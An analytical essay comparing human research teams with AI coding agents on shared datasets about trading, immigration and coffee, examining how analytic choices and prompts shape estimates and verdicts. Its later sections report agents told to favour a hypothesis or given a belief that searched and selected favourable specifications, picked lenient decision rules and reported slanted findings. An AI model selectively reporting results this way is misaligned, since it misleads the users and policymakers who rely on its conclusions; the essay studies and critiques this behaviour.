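| Clients' share of volume | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Clients' realised spread | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Share of client trades made with market orders | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 21.4 | 4.5 |

Huang and colleagues summarise the AI estimates as less dispersed than the human ones. By this measure, that is true for three of the six trends. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles supports their summary better, since it was narrower for the AI runs on every trend except market orders. The median estimates also differed. For market efficiency, the median was a fall of 0.2% a year for GPT-5.2 and 1.1% for the human teams, a small difference compared with the spread among the humans.

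Gao and Xiao suggest that disagreement among agents could serve as a lower bound on disagreement among humans, because people would split over every choice that divides agents, and over others too. The results for market orders count against this as a general rule, because the AI runs varied about five times as much as the human teams. A tenth of the AI runs found growth of 120% a year or more, possibly because the exchange began flagging market orders only in November 2009. A program that counted all earlier trades as non-market orders would find an enormous increase.

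### Tracing the difference to single choices

To find out which choices separated the humans from the AI, Huang and colleagues used the list of forks that Menkveld and colleagues had drawn up for each hypothesis. The list for market efficiency has seven forks, which combine into 1,440 possible analyses. Human teams had reported their choices in a questionnaire. For the AI runs, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each program and picked the closest option at every fork. The researchers then matched each team and each run to the listed analysis most like its own, and compared the estimates from those analyses.

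An option can explain a difference between two groups only if it changes the estimate and one group chooses it more often. Huang and colleagues therefore multiply each option's effect on the median efficiency estimate by the difference in how often the groups chose it. On their scale, averaging period-by-period percentage changes instead of fitting a trend lowered the median by 2.83, and 58% of the human teams but none of the AI runs did this. The product is about 1.64, the largest for any option. Leaving outliers alone raised the median by 0.59, and the AI runs did so 34 percentage points more often, for a product of 0.20. These products rank the choices but do not isolate the effect of each, because analysts who made one choice often made certain others too.

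For market efficiency, the AI runs hardly ever cleaned the data beyond what their programs needed in order to run:

| Choice | Human teams | GPT-5.2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed or capped extreme values | 34% | 0% |
| Removed trading near the opening or close | 24% | 0% |
| Excluded certain days | 16% | 1% |
| Used daily data for the trend | 32% | 1% |
| Fitted a trend line | 36% | 100% |

When each estimate was replaced by the one from its matched analysis, the AI runs had a narrower interquartile range than the human teams on all six trends, and a range of zero on two of them, including market orders. This confirms that GPT-5.2 kept to a few of the listed options. The wide spread in the market-order results that the runs had reported must therefore have come from something outside the list, such as a mistake in the code.

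The matching makes the human teams' estimates look more spread out than they were. For market efficiency, the lowest matched estimate for a human team was a fall of about 158,000% a year, while the lowest estimate any team had reported was a fall of 171%. Menkveld and colleagues also found that estimates from the listed analyses poorly predicted what the teams reported. The method is therefore better for identifying which choices strongly affect estimates than for measuring how much real analysts' results differ.

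### A bias that the AI avoided

Those enormous figures come from averaging daily percentage changes and scaling the result up to a year. Suppose clients' share of volume alternates between 40% and 50% from one day to the next, with no trend. The daily changes are +25% and −20%, which average +2.5%. Over 250 trading days, that adds up to growth of 625% a year. A trend line fitted to the same numbers would be almost flat. Yearly averages would also be nearly constant, so the bias shrinks with yearly data. For market efficiency, Menkveld and colleagues obtained median changes of about −23,000% with daily data, −200% with monthly data and −4.6% with yearly data.

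Huang and colleagues describe this as a downward bias, which fits their efficiency results. But for clients' share of volume, the same choices produced huge increases, as in the example. The direction of the bias probably depends on the measure. Most efficiency measures rise as prices depart further from a random walk, so a spurious rise in the measure counts as a fall in efficiency.

GPT-5.2 always fitted a trend line, which avoided the problem. Huang and colleagues define an AI "error" as a systematic departure from the human results, so avoiding a human bias counts as an error. Menkveld, in a post on his website, calls that error benevolent and grants that the human gold standard is debatable. O'Donovan (2026), discussing *AI "Errors"*, says this definition treats the human distribution as a benchmark for accepted practice. The study can therefore show that GPT-5.2 works differently from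 finance researchers, but whether it works worse has to be judged separately for each choice.

AI models in general may not share this good habit. Huang and colleagues also tested three earlier OpenAI models and describe their choices as similar. But by their counts, these models averaged percentage changes in 169 of 462 runs (37%). They rarely used daily data, so they would mostly have avoided the worst of the bias. Still, a default that changes between releases does little to protect users who don't know it exists.

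### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Gao and Xiao emphasise how much their agents disagreed, while Huang and colleagues emphasise how narrow the AI's choices were. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) concludes that agents disagree much as human teams do. It has the same design as Gao and Xiao's study, with 150 Claude Code agents and the same SPY data, so it is safer not to count it as separate evidence.

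Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the studies compared. Gao and Xiao asked mostly new questions and warn against comparing their spreads directly with the human ones. Only Huang and colleagues had people and AI work on the same data and questions. They also used a single model for their main results, while Gao and Xiao pooled two with different styles. But both studies asked about market efficiency, so the choices made on that question can be compared directly.

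| Choice for market efficiency | Human teams | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation as the measure | 37% | 87% | 0% | 29% |
| Daily data for the trend | 32% | 93% | 72% | 1% |
| Regression on a time trend | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All 308 AI runs in the two studies estimated the change by regressing on a time trend, as about a third of the human teams did. The models differed from one another more than any of them agreed with the humans on the choice of measure and the use of daily data. Predictions of Sonnet's choices based only on the GPT-5.2 results would have been badly wrong.

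The different set-ups probably explain part of this. GPT-5.2 wrote its code before any analysis of the data, so its choices could hardly depend on patterns in them. This is close to what Gelman and Loken write as T(y; φ), a test with the analysis choices φ fixed in advance. The Claude agents could look at the data and revise their choices. About 15% of them trimmed or capped extreme values. GPT-5.2 never did, perhaps because it had not seen any extreme values.

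The prompts may also have influenced the agents' choice of method. Huang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to process the files and compute its measures month by month, presumably to save memory, which could have steered it away from daily data. Gao and Xiao asked their agents for an average yearly change and gave a linear decline as an example, which could have encouraged the agents to fit a trend line. A model's apparent default may therefore be partly a response to wording that wasn't meant as advice on method.

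Both studies also concern heavily traded markets, which the models' training data probably covers extensively. In less familiar fields, agents may default less consistently to the same choices, and they have varied more on survey data.

### Agreement on a default

The volume results support the prediction that rerunning an agent will often give a different answer, because the question left a decisive choice open and runs of the same model chose differently. Other results suggest that runs may instead agree on a default, and the reader may never learn that there was a choice.

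Rerunning the agent does not expose such a default. Trying a different model may expose it, as Opus would for a Sonnet user asking about market efficiency, but not if all the models share the same default. The surest check is to list the options that analysts in the field use and run the ones the agent did not choose, which is how Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 left outliers untreated.

Large automated projects face the same difficulty. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI to reanalyse published finance papers in many ways, but ran the process only once per paper and had a single AI auditor rate the options. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know how using different agents would change the list of choices. Repeating the process with the same model would measure some of that uncertainty but could miss any option the model never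 considers.

Neither trading study tests whether agents disclose their choices. GPT-5.2 produced code and a table of results, but no written report to compare them with. The Claude agents did write reports, but Gao and Xiao took the choices from the code and did not check which of them the reports mentioned. In their slides, Huang and colleagues call for an audit of the forks that an AI "silently picks". Such an audit has to cover steps that the agent never took. If a program caps extreme values, a reader can find that line in the code and check whether the report mentions it, but if the program leaves them alone, the code may contain no trace of the decision.

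## Immigration and social policy: the same survey for human teams and agents

Both trading studies compared numerical estimates. But someone who asks whether a hypothesis is true usually wants a verdict, and analysts can draw opposite verdicts from similar numbers. Human teams and AI agents have both used the same survey to test whether immigration makes the public less supportive of social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Researchers recorded both groups' verdicts as well as their estimates.

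### Seventy-three teams

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave this question to 161 researchers in 73 teams, most of them sociologists or political scientists. The data came from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which asks people in many countries whether government should be responsible for six things, such as providing health care, housing and jobs. The teams could use 31 countries and up to five waves between 1985 and 2016. They had two measures of immigration, the stock (immigrants as a percentage of the population) and the flow (the net change in the stock).

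Each team first reproduced a 2014 study that had mostly failed to support the hypothesis. The team then designed its own test, submitted the plan before running it, and reported its estimates and a conclusion. Everyone who finished became a co-author regardless of the results.

The 71 teams produced 1,253 estimates. About a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 16.9% were significantly positive, and a little over half did not differ significantly from zero. The teams drew 89 conclusions, because 16 of them judged stock and flow separately. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these conclusions, found support for it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12. Two conclusions picked at random would differ 39% of the time on whether the evidence supported the hypothesis.

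Breznau and colleagues then looked for the causes of the variation. They catalogued 166 decisions, from the choice of countries to the type of regression, and tested how well the 107 decisions shared by at least three teams predicted the estimates. The design choices explained 2.6% of the total variance, and the researchers' expertise and beliefs explained at most 1.2%. With 95.2% unexplained, Breznau and colleagues concluded that a "hidden universe" of small, idiosyncratic decisions had shaped the results.

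However, unexplained variance is weak evidence of hidden decisions. Breznau and colleagues also had a computer generate about 2,300 specifications from a list of options. These involved no hidden decisions, yet 23 listed choices explained only about 16% of the variance. Some choices may matter only in combination with others, which a statistical model that mostly adds up separate effects will miss. The explained share is even lower for the human teams, so undocumented decisions may well have contributed, but sampling error may have too.

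### Small effects and divided conclusions

Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, objected that the estimates hardly varied. For 90% of them, a one-unit increase in immigration was associated with a change in support of no more than 0.037 standard deviations in either direction, while even a "small" effect is conventionally about 0.2. The teams had tens of thousands of respondents, so even tiny effects could be statistically significant.

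Mathur and colleagues then removed the scatter due to sampling error and estimated that 90% of the underlying effects were within 0.014 of zero. If both sets of effects are roughly normally distributed, the ratio of their variances is (0.014/0.037)², or about 0.14. Differences between the underlying effects would then account for only about a seventh of the variance, leaving little for the teams' choices to explain. The true share is probably higher, because standard methods treat sampling errors as independent and so remove too much scatter when analysts share the same respondents. But even without this correction, the range of 0.037 is small.

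In *Reply to Mathur et al*, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) agreed that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes. They also pointed out that the teams had relied on statistical significance. Teams with more significant results in the predicted direction were more likely to declare the hypothesis supported (a correlation of 0.55). The teams therefore mostly agreed that any effect was tiny but disagreed about whether it existed.

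Another critic, Engzell (2023), argued in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams had tested several hypotheses. Two measures of immigration and six areas of policy give 12 combinations, and immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for pensions. Engzell also noted that the 174 estimates in the 2014 study had varied about as widely as the teams' estimates, which meant that much of the supposedly hidden variation was visible within a single paper. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. People who give questions to AI agents will often be in the same situation.

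### Researchers' views on immigration

The 2022 study found no significant association between researchers' attitudes and their results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the data and found one. Before starting work, the researchers had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. Adjusting for discipline, expertise and team size widened the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams from 0.033 to 0.085.

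Borjas and Breznau attribute 68% of the adjusted gap to five design decisions:

- whether to merge the survey questions into one outcome
- whether to use stock or flow
- whether to use a multilevel model for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 wave

They say the earlier analysis missed the link because it adjusted for the design choices through which a researcher's views would affect the estimate.

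The 68% figure is probably too high. Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates for each combination of the five decisions, then compared the averages of the combinations that each group used. But the 71 teams used 58 combinations, so some averages must come from very few teams. If only one team used a combination, the average is that team's result, and the method attributes all of it to the five decisions.

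Researchers also dispute whether the link exists. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), who had earlier reanalysed the red-card data, say in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* that a coding error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams. They find no significant association after correcting the error, and none when they construct and weight the estimates as in the 2022 paper. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the claim of a coding error false and stand by their conclusions. Only nine of the 71 teams opposed immigration, so a few teams can easily change the result. It is therefore risky to treat ideological bias among the human teams as an established fact against which to judge AI agents.

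### Forty runs by two agents

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the task to two AI agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Both models now have successors. Each agent completed 20 independent runs with the same prompt, and the researchers compared the runs with 20 of the human teams, chosen at random.

In each run, the agent had to write a plan of up to 750 words before analysing anything. It then wrote and ran its code, reported its estimates and chose one of three conclusions: support, lack of support or not testable. The agents learned from the prompt that an earlier study had found no general effect. The human teams knew this from reproducing that study, so both groups had a reason to expect a null result. The agents could search the web, where the human teams' results are available, although the rules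 prohibited consulting published results.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Average per team or run | 17 | 53 | 18 |
| Significantly negative | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| 95% interval includes zero | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significantly positive | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |

The percentages give every team or run equal weight. In all three groups, most intervals included zero, and each agent's average estimate was −0.008, well within the range that Mathur and colleagues had called negligible. But among the significant results, the human teams found almost as many positive effects as negative ones, while Claude Code found five times as many negative effects as positive ones. Someone who looked only at Claude Code's significant estimates would think the hypothesis much better supported than the human results suggest.

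The number of estimates is a poor measure of how thoroughly an agent explored the options. One Claude Code run produced 107 specifications, and three Codex runs stopped after two. About a third of Claude Code's specifications matched another on every choice the researchers coded, and one specification appeared 18 times. Most of these duplicates came from repeated robustness checks on a preferred analysis.

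### How similar two specifications are

Alizadeh and colleagues compared the choices themselves by recording whether each specification had each of 174 features, such as using the 2006 wave or adjusting for national income. They calculated the Jaccard similarity of each pair of specifications, which is the number of features both have divided by the number that at least one has.

Suppose specification A uses the stock of immigrants, the 2006 and 2016 waves, linear regression and an adjustment for national income. Specification B uses the stock, the 2006 wave, logistic regression and adjustments for national income and unemployment. Seven choices appear in at least one specification and three appear in both (stock, 2006 and national income), so their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. The measure ignores options that neither specification uses. If it counted those as agreement, A and B would match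 on 170 of the 174 questions and look almost identical.

The median similarity between two specifications was about 0.45 for both the human teams and Claude Code, and 0.70 for Codex. More than nine in ten of each agent's pairs came from different runs, so the agents' figures mainly reflect differences between runs. Alizadeh and colleagues say that Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams and that Claude Code exceeded it. That is true of the number of specifications, but by the similarity measure Claude Code was about as varied as the human teams and Codex was much less varied.

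The measure also depends on how finely the researchers divided up the choices. Each country counts as a separate question, so if A and B included the same 13 countries, their similarity would rise from 3/7 to 16/20, or 0.80, though they would still differ in their waves, regression method and covariates. Counting countries separately probably explains part of the high figure for Codex. According to the researchers' automated coding, which they describe as approximate, about 96% of Codex specifications included France, Norway and Japan, compared with 61% of Claude Code's.

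A quarter of the sampled human teams included Eastern European countries, but only two Claude Code runs and one Codex run did. The agents' instructions were to focus on advanced welfare-state democracies, which may have narrowed their choice of countries. The two agents differed from each other on other decisions. For example, Codex used linear regression in 95% of its runs and logistic regression in none, while Claude Code used each in 70% of its runs.

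Claude Code also put stock and flow into the same regression in its main specification, whereas Codex usually tested them separately. Including both changes the estimand, because the stock coefficient then compares places with the same recent inflow. Some human teams also used this joint approach, although Alizadeh and colleagues describe it as absent from human practice. They coded both measures as present in about a third of the human specifications, and Breznau and colleagues mention several teams that ran six extra models this way.

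These differences in method had only a limited effect on the estimates. In Codex's runs, 15 major decisions explained 22% of the variation among estimates from the same run, compared with 1% for Claude Code and 2% for the human teams. The corresponding figures for variation between runs or between teams are much less reliable when there are only 20 runs or teams. For the human teams, the share explained was 20% in the full set but about 81% among the 20 sampled teams.

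### From estimates to a verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues separate an analysis into two layers. The design layer contains the choices that produce the estimates, such as the sample, measures and regression model. The verdict layer contains the rule for drawing a conclusion from those estimates and the written account of what the estimates mean.

A run might find negative coefficients for five of the six policies, two of them significant. The hypothesis fails if the rule requires at least four significant negative coefficients, but succeeds if one is enough or if the rule counts only the direction of the coefficients. Three analysts with the same code and tables could therefore reach different conclusions by applying different rules.

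Human researchers have the same freedom in drawing conclusions from their results. Breznau and colleagues found that the share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions. Rewolinski and colleagues also found that an agent's conclusions about red cards varied more than its statistical models did.

With the neutral prompt, two of Claude Code's 20 runs and three of Codex's 20 supported the immigration hypothesis. Two runs picked at random would therefore disagree 19% of the time for Claude Code and 27% for Codex, compared with 39% for the human conclusions. These figures are rough because there were so few runs, but they provide no evidence that the agents' conclusions varied more than the experts' did. Claude Code's conclusions were this consistent even though its specifications varied about as much as the human ones, probably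 because nearly all reasonable analyses of these data give an effect close to zero.

### An assigned belief

In another 20 runs per agent, the researchers began the prompt by telling the agent to act as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and who favoured tougher immigration laws. The average estimate moved slightly away from the assigned belief, from −0.008 to −0.007 for both agents. The number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, increases that chance could easily produce.

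Alizadeh and colleagues say that the persona reorganised the agents' methods. Claude Code included more countries. For instance, the share of its specifications that included Italy rose by 37.5 percentage points. Codex more often adjusted for fixed differences between countries and between years. But the researchers also report that no change in any single decision was statistically detectable. If half of all runs make a given choice, the difference between two sets of 20 runs has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so among nearly 200 decisions, chance alone would probably produce several shifts of more than 30 points. The shifts in the two agents were also uncorrelated, so the persona had no common effect on their methods. It may have changed how the agents worked, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the average estimates did not change.

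Alizadeh and colleagues contrast this with human researchers, whose views supposedly do affect their estimates. They compared the third of human teams most opposed to immigration with the middle third and found average estimates of −0.013 and −0.001. This contrast is also weak. The difference is small, the wider claim about ideology is disputed, and the most opposed third contains 24 teams, but Borjas and Breznau counted only nine teams as opposed to immigration. Holding a political view for years also has little in common with being given one in a prompt. In an experiment on coffee, social media and gut bacteria, telling agents what to believe did affect their results, so the null result for agents here may not extend to other questions.

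### An instruction to favour the hypothesis

For a third set of runs, the researchers told the agents to try different defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table shows averages across the 20 runs in each condition.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, favouring | Codex, neutral | Codex, favouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly negative estimates | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
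| Runs that supported the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts that were supportive rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates changed little. The increase in significantly negative estimates was within the margin of error, though 20 runs are too few to rule out a real increase of that size.

The verdict could change so much because the neutral runs already included supporting results. An average neutral run by Claude Code contained about 53 estimates, about ten of them significantly negative. An agent told to select favourable results could use those ten without finding new ones. Running many specifications would be an advantage in a report that gave them all equal attention, but it also gave the agent more results to select from.

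Claude Code did change its methods. The share of its specifications that used linear regression fell from 60% to 22%, and the share with clustered standard errors fell from 36% to 20%. In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents under similar instructions had also used less cautious methods and reached more favourable verdicts. Codex's verdicts hardly changed, and its share of significantly positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. The large shift therefore appeared in one agent on one question, and a user can't assume that another agent will comply or resist to the same degree.

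Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. In their final count, 11 of the 20 neutral plans stated what result would count as support, compared with eight of the 20 under the favouring instruction. Of the 12 runs under that instruction without such a rule, at least ten supported the hypothesis.

But 18 runs supported the hypothesis in all, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported it. Leaving out the rule can't be the main explanation if runs with a rule reached the same verdict about as often. Changes in the type of rule and in how the agent used it explain the result better. Strict rules that required a certain number of significant coefficients appeared in six neutral plans but only two plans written under the favouring instruction. Ten neutral conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with two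 under the favouring instruction. In one run, the agent acknowledged that its conclusion depended on which summary it chose, then picked the more lenient one. A decision rule offers little protection if the agent writes it after reading an instruction to favour the hypothesis. Someone else would have to write the rule and check that the agent applied it.

### Reporting estimates and verdicts separately

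A specification curve of Claude Code's estimates would have looked much the same with and without the favouring instruction, so anyone relying on it would have missed that the verdicts had reversed. In the human study, Breznau and colleagues emphasised the split between significant and non-significant results, and readers could easily miss that nearly all the estimates were close to zero. A study of AI agents should therefore report the spread of the estimates and the spread of the conclusions separately. Most readers will act on the conclusion, and a policymaker who reads that immigration erodes support for the welfare state is unlikely to check the individual estimates.

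The rate at which runs agree does not show which conclusion most of them reached. Two randomly chosen runs of Claude Code disagree 19% of the time whether 2 or 18 of the 20 runs support the hypothesis. Someone who reran the agent to check its verdict under each prompt would have found the two opposite verdicts equally stable. Researchers therefore need to publish the share of runs that reached each conclusion, together with the prompt.

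Researchers can also apply one fixed rule to the estimates from every run to decide whether they support the hypothesis. If the verdicts then agree, the original disagreement came from interpretation, and if they still differ, the analyses produced different evidence. Readers could make this check if each report stated its rule and listed all its estimates, but none of Codex's 20 neutral plans contained an explicit rule. Even a reader who had the plan and the code could not have known in advance which results Codex would accept as support for the hypothesis.

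## Coffee, social media and gut bacteria: agents told what to believe

When Alizadeh and colleagues told two agents to believe that immigration erodes support for social policy, the agents' average estimates hardly changed. But when Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned agents beliefs on the same question and three others, the agents' findings followed those beliefs. One of the other questions was how coffee affects health, using data from NHANES, the survey behind the red meat curve. The coffee experiment is therefore closer to ordinary observational epidemiology than the ones on soccer, markets or immigration.

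### Four questions and 16,000 specifications

| Question | Data | Opposed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration and support for social programmes | ISSP, about 152,000 people in five waves from 1985 to 2016 | immigration laws should be tougher, or more relaxed |
| Coffee and health | NHANES, adults in four two-year cycles between 2013 and 2023 | against coffee, or in favour of it |
| Social media and teenagers' mental health | Youth Risk Behavior survey, about 51,000 US high school students in 2019, 2021 and 2023 | social media does harm, or it does not |
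| Gut bacteria and body mass index | American Gut Project, 5,912 people | gut bacteria matter, or they do not |

For immigration and coffee, the opposed beliefs concern the direction of an effect. For the other two questions, they concern whether an effect exists.

Miao and colleagues ran 160 agents, 20 for each belief on each question. The agents were copies of Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, which now has a successor. A short persona prompt gave each agent its belief. For example, the anti-immigration prompt described a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought that existing evidence mostly showed that immigration undermines support for redistribution. None of the prompts specified a particular result, and those for opposed beliefs all ended with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously.

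Each agent then worked through ten rounds, fitting ten specifications in each. It varied the outcome, the exposure, the statistical method, the sample, the time period, the construction of variables and the covariates, and it could see its results from earlier rounds. After the tenth round it had to choose one of its 100 specifications as its main finding. Together, the 160 agents fitted about 16,000 specifications and reported 160 of them as main findings.

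This design encourages searching. The instructions for the immigration task included a reminder of the agents' perspective at the start of each round and a note that different covariates can change the sign of an estimate. A user who just asks whether coffee is healthy would give no such instructions. The results show how an assigned belief can affect an agent that must search widely and then pick one answer, but not every agent works that way.

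### How coffee can look harmful or protective

The coffee question allowed more choices than the red meat question. Every red meat specification used death from any cause as the outcome, but "health" can mean many things, so the agents could choose the outcome as well as the measure of coffee drinking, the years, the adults to include and the covariates. The agents' conclusions on this question and the other three differed in line with their assigned beliefs.

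An invented example shows how ordinary decisions could produce opposite answers about coffee. Suppose coffee has no effect on heart disease, and 12% of heavy smokers and 8% of light smokers have the disease. Among smokers, 75% of coffee drinkers smoke heavily, compared with 25% of those who avoid coffee. An analyst who records smoking only as yes or no will find heart disease in 11% of the smokers who drink coffee and 9% of those who don't. The analysis has adjusted for smoking, but coffee still appears to raise smokers' risk by 22%.

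Now suppose another analyst has measured smoking perfectly and compares 1,000 coffee drinkers with 1,000 people who don't drink coffee. Each group originally contained 100 people with heart disease, but 20 of the ill coffee drinkers gave up coffee after their diagnosis. The survey finds heart disease in 80 of 980 current drinkers (8.2%) and 120 of 1,020 non-drinkers (11.8%), a ratio of 0.69, so coffee now appears to protect the heart. As in the cross-sectional analyses of marriage, the illness came before the interview and affected who was in each group.

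Recording how many cigarettes people smoke would remove the first distortion. To avoid the second, an analyst could choose an outcome such as undiagnosed high blood sugar, because people don't give up coffee over an illness they don't know they have. But a short methods section could make either flawed analysis sound reasonable, and an agent with 100 attempts is likely to come across both.

### Search and selection

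Miao and colleagues measured when the two sides drew apart. For each belief, they averaged the estimates in each round and compared them with the average of the final reports. The difference between the sides in the final reports can then be split into three parts:

final gap = gap in round 1 + (gap in round 10 − gap in round 1) + (final gap − gap in round 10)

In round 1, agents with opposed beliefs barely differed, so an experiment that stopped there would have suggested that assigned beliefs hardly matter. The second part, which Miao and colleagues call exploration, measures how far the two sides drifted apart as they revised their specifications. The third part, selection, measures how much further apart they moved when each agent chose its main finding. Both exploration and selection added to the gap.

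The labels are approximate, because an agent that found a convenient result in round 4, moved on and then returned to it at the end would count toward selection even though it found the result by searching. The comparison still shows that the assigned belief had little influence on the agents' first ideas and much more on what they did after seeing results. The final report is close to what Gelman and Loken call T(y; φ_best(y)), where the analyst runs many tests and reports the "best" one, except that here the assigned belief influenced what counted as best.

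The immigration runs show how a search through specifications can drift toward one result. Miao and colleagues added 20 agents with no assigned belief, pooled the specifications from all 60 runs and kept the 4,392 that passed a methodological review. The median estimate was slightly negative, and 71% were below zero. The measure of immigration had the largest influence on the sign. For a specification with an otherwise even chance of a positive estimate, using the stock of immigrants would cut that chance to about 10%, and using the flow would raise it to about 84%.

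The pro-immigration agents' odds of using the flow were 2.2 times those of the anti-immigration agents, and their odds of using the stock were 0.62 times as high. In general, the more positive the estimates an option tended to give, the more the pro-immigration agents favoured it (a rank correlation of 0.72). Each side thus slanted its whole set of specifications before choosing from it, so even a reader who saw all 100 of an agent's specifications would have seen a slanted sample.

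A statistical model could also predict the sign of an estimate from a description of the specification. Given one specification that produced a positive estimate and one that produced a negative estimate, it ranked them correctly 92% of the time. It may be less accurate on new analyses, because the specifications were split at random and near-copies from the same run could appear in both the training and the test data. Still, the result fits the idea that an agent can learn within a few rounds which choices produce which results.

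### Shuffled data and a fixed estimand

Miao and colleagues tested whether the two sides disagreed because the immigration data contain real but conflicting patterns. They shuffled the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey wave, which broke any systematic link between immigration and attitudes but left the attitudes and other country data unchanged. Agents with opposed beliefs still reported different effects, both with Claude Code and with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4.

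The two sides can therefore disagree even if there is no true effect. As with red meat, about 5% of specifications would be significant by chance alone, so an agent with 100 specifications would have an average of five significant ones to choose from.

In another variation, every agent had to estimate the effect of the stock of immigrants on a combined score of support for social policy. The gap remained even though agents could no longer switch outcomes or exposures. In the marriage and red-card studies, much of the disagreement came from analysts answering different questions, but here the assigned belief still influenced the answer through the choice of countries, waves, covariates and model. Some agents may still have estimated different quantities, since an effect within countries over time is not the same as a difference between countries.

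Miao and colleagues also compared the agents with 42 of the human teams that had analysed the same survey, and report that the agents reproduced 72% of the human ideological gap in effect estimates. The match is less exact than that figure suggests, because they classified human teams as anti-immigration if the teams strongly believed the hypothesis. A researcher can expect immigration to reduce support for welfare without wanting tougher immigration laws. Borjas and Breznau had classified teams by their views on immigration law, and the gap they found is itself in dispute. A gap of similar size also doesn't show that people and agents arrived at it in the same way. Alizadeh and colleagues found no sign that agents with an assigned belief changed the same analytic decisions that supposedly separate human researchers with different views.

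### What the reviewers approved

Opposite conclusions would be less worrying if one side had made obvious mistakes, so Miao and colleagues had each final analysis reviewed. A Claude agent first checked the statistical inference and repaired it where necessary. GPT-5.4 then judged three times whether the analysis had an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy, and 86% of the analyses passed.

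Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics applied the same test to 40 analyses, ten from each question, with three reviewers for each analysis. In 78% of cases, at least two of the three reviewers passed the analysis, but agreement about which analyses were flawed was low. Three reviewers who each passed 70% of analyses at random would reach a majority just as often. The human reviews are therefore weak evidence that the analyses were sound.

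The review criterion was also lenient by design. For the immigration question, reviewers were instructed to pass anything a competent researcher could defend, even if they would have chosen differently, and not to fail an analysis for limitations that any reasonable analysis of the survey would share, such as an unmeasured confounder. This allowed very different analyses. In the two sample summaries in the instructions, one analysis used 58,270 individual respondents and the other used 55 averages for countries in particular years.

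Passing the review shows only that an analysis looks defensible on its own. The estimate may still be far from the true effect, the analysis may not be typical of the agent's 100 attempts, and its p-value may not have the usual meaning. Reviewers read a structured summary of one specification, so they could not see what the agent had tried and rejected.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives an example of analyses that were methodologically sound but selected for their results. The researchers asked GPT-6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model, to study how a minimum-wage increase affected fast-food employment and to report the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of its analyses methodologically sound. But when the researchers reran the agent on random parts of the data, it chose its original specification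 12.6% of the time if that specification gave a p-value at least as low as it had originally, and 7.2% of the time if it didn't.

Comparing the final code with the report would not have exposed the search either, because Miao and colleagues told each agent to submit a clean script, without comments, that included code for its chosen model but not the other 99. A report could describe every line of that script accurately, leaving no decision in the code undisclosed, and still omit the search. The agents were following instructions, so the omission isn't evidence that agents conceal their searches when left to themselves. A reader needs the log of a run as well as the final code to find out how many specifications an agent tried.

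### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. They call it the m-value, short for multiverse value:

m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

Here t₀ is the reported result, often expressed as a z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error), and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a reference set. The formula finds the share of analyses with results at or below t₀ and the share at or above it, then doubles the smaller share. Unlike a p-value, which is based on how the results of one analysis would vary across new datasets, an m-value is based on how results vary across different analyses of the same data.

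For example, Gunsilius and colleagues had an agent report that countries with more immigrants showed less support for helping the unemployed, a statistically significant result (z = −2.63, p = 0.012). They then used 60 runs to build a reference set of 811 analyses of the same data. About 12% of these had a z-statistic of −2.63 or lower, which gives an m-value of 0.23.

One human team's estimate had a z-statistic of −12.2, which gave it an m-value of 0.03 when compared with the 4,392 specifications that Miao and colleagues had collected. About 1.5% of those specifications, or some 66, must therefore have given results at least as negative.

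Miao and colleagues use AI agents to collect the reference set, because human researchers rarely record every model they try. In their procedure, called Agentic Bootstrap, they run agents with opposed and neutral personas, log every specification and keep those that pass review. Each run costs about $1.68, so 60 runs on immigration cost around $100, much less than organising dozens of human teams.

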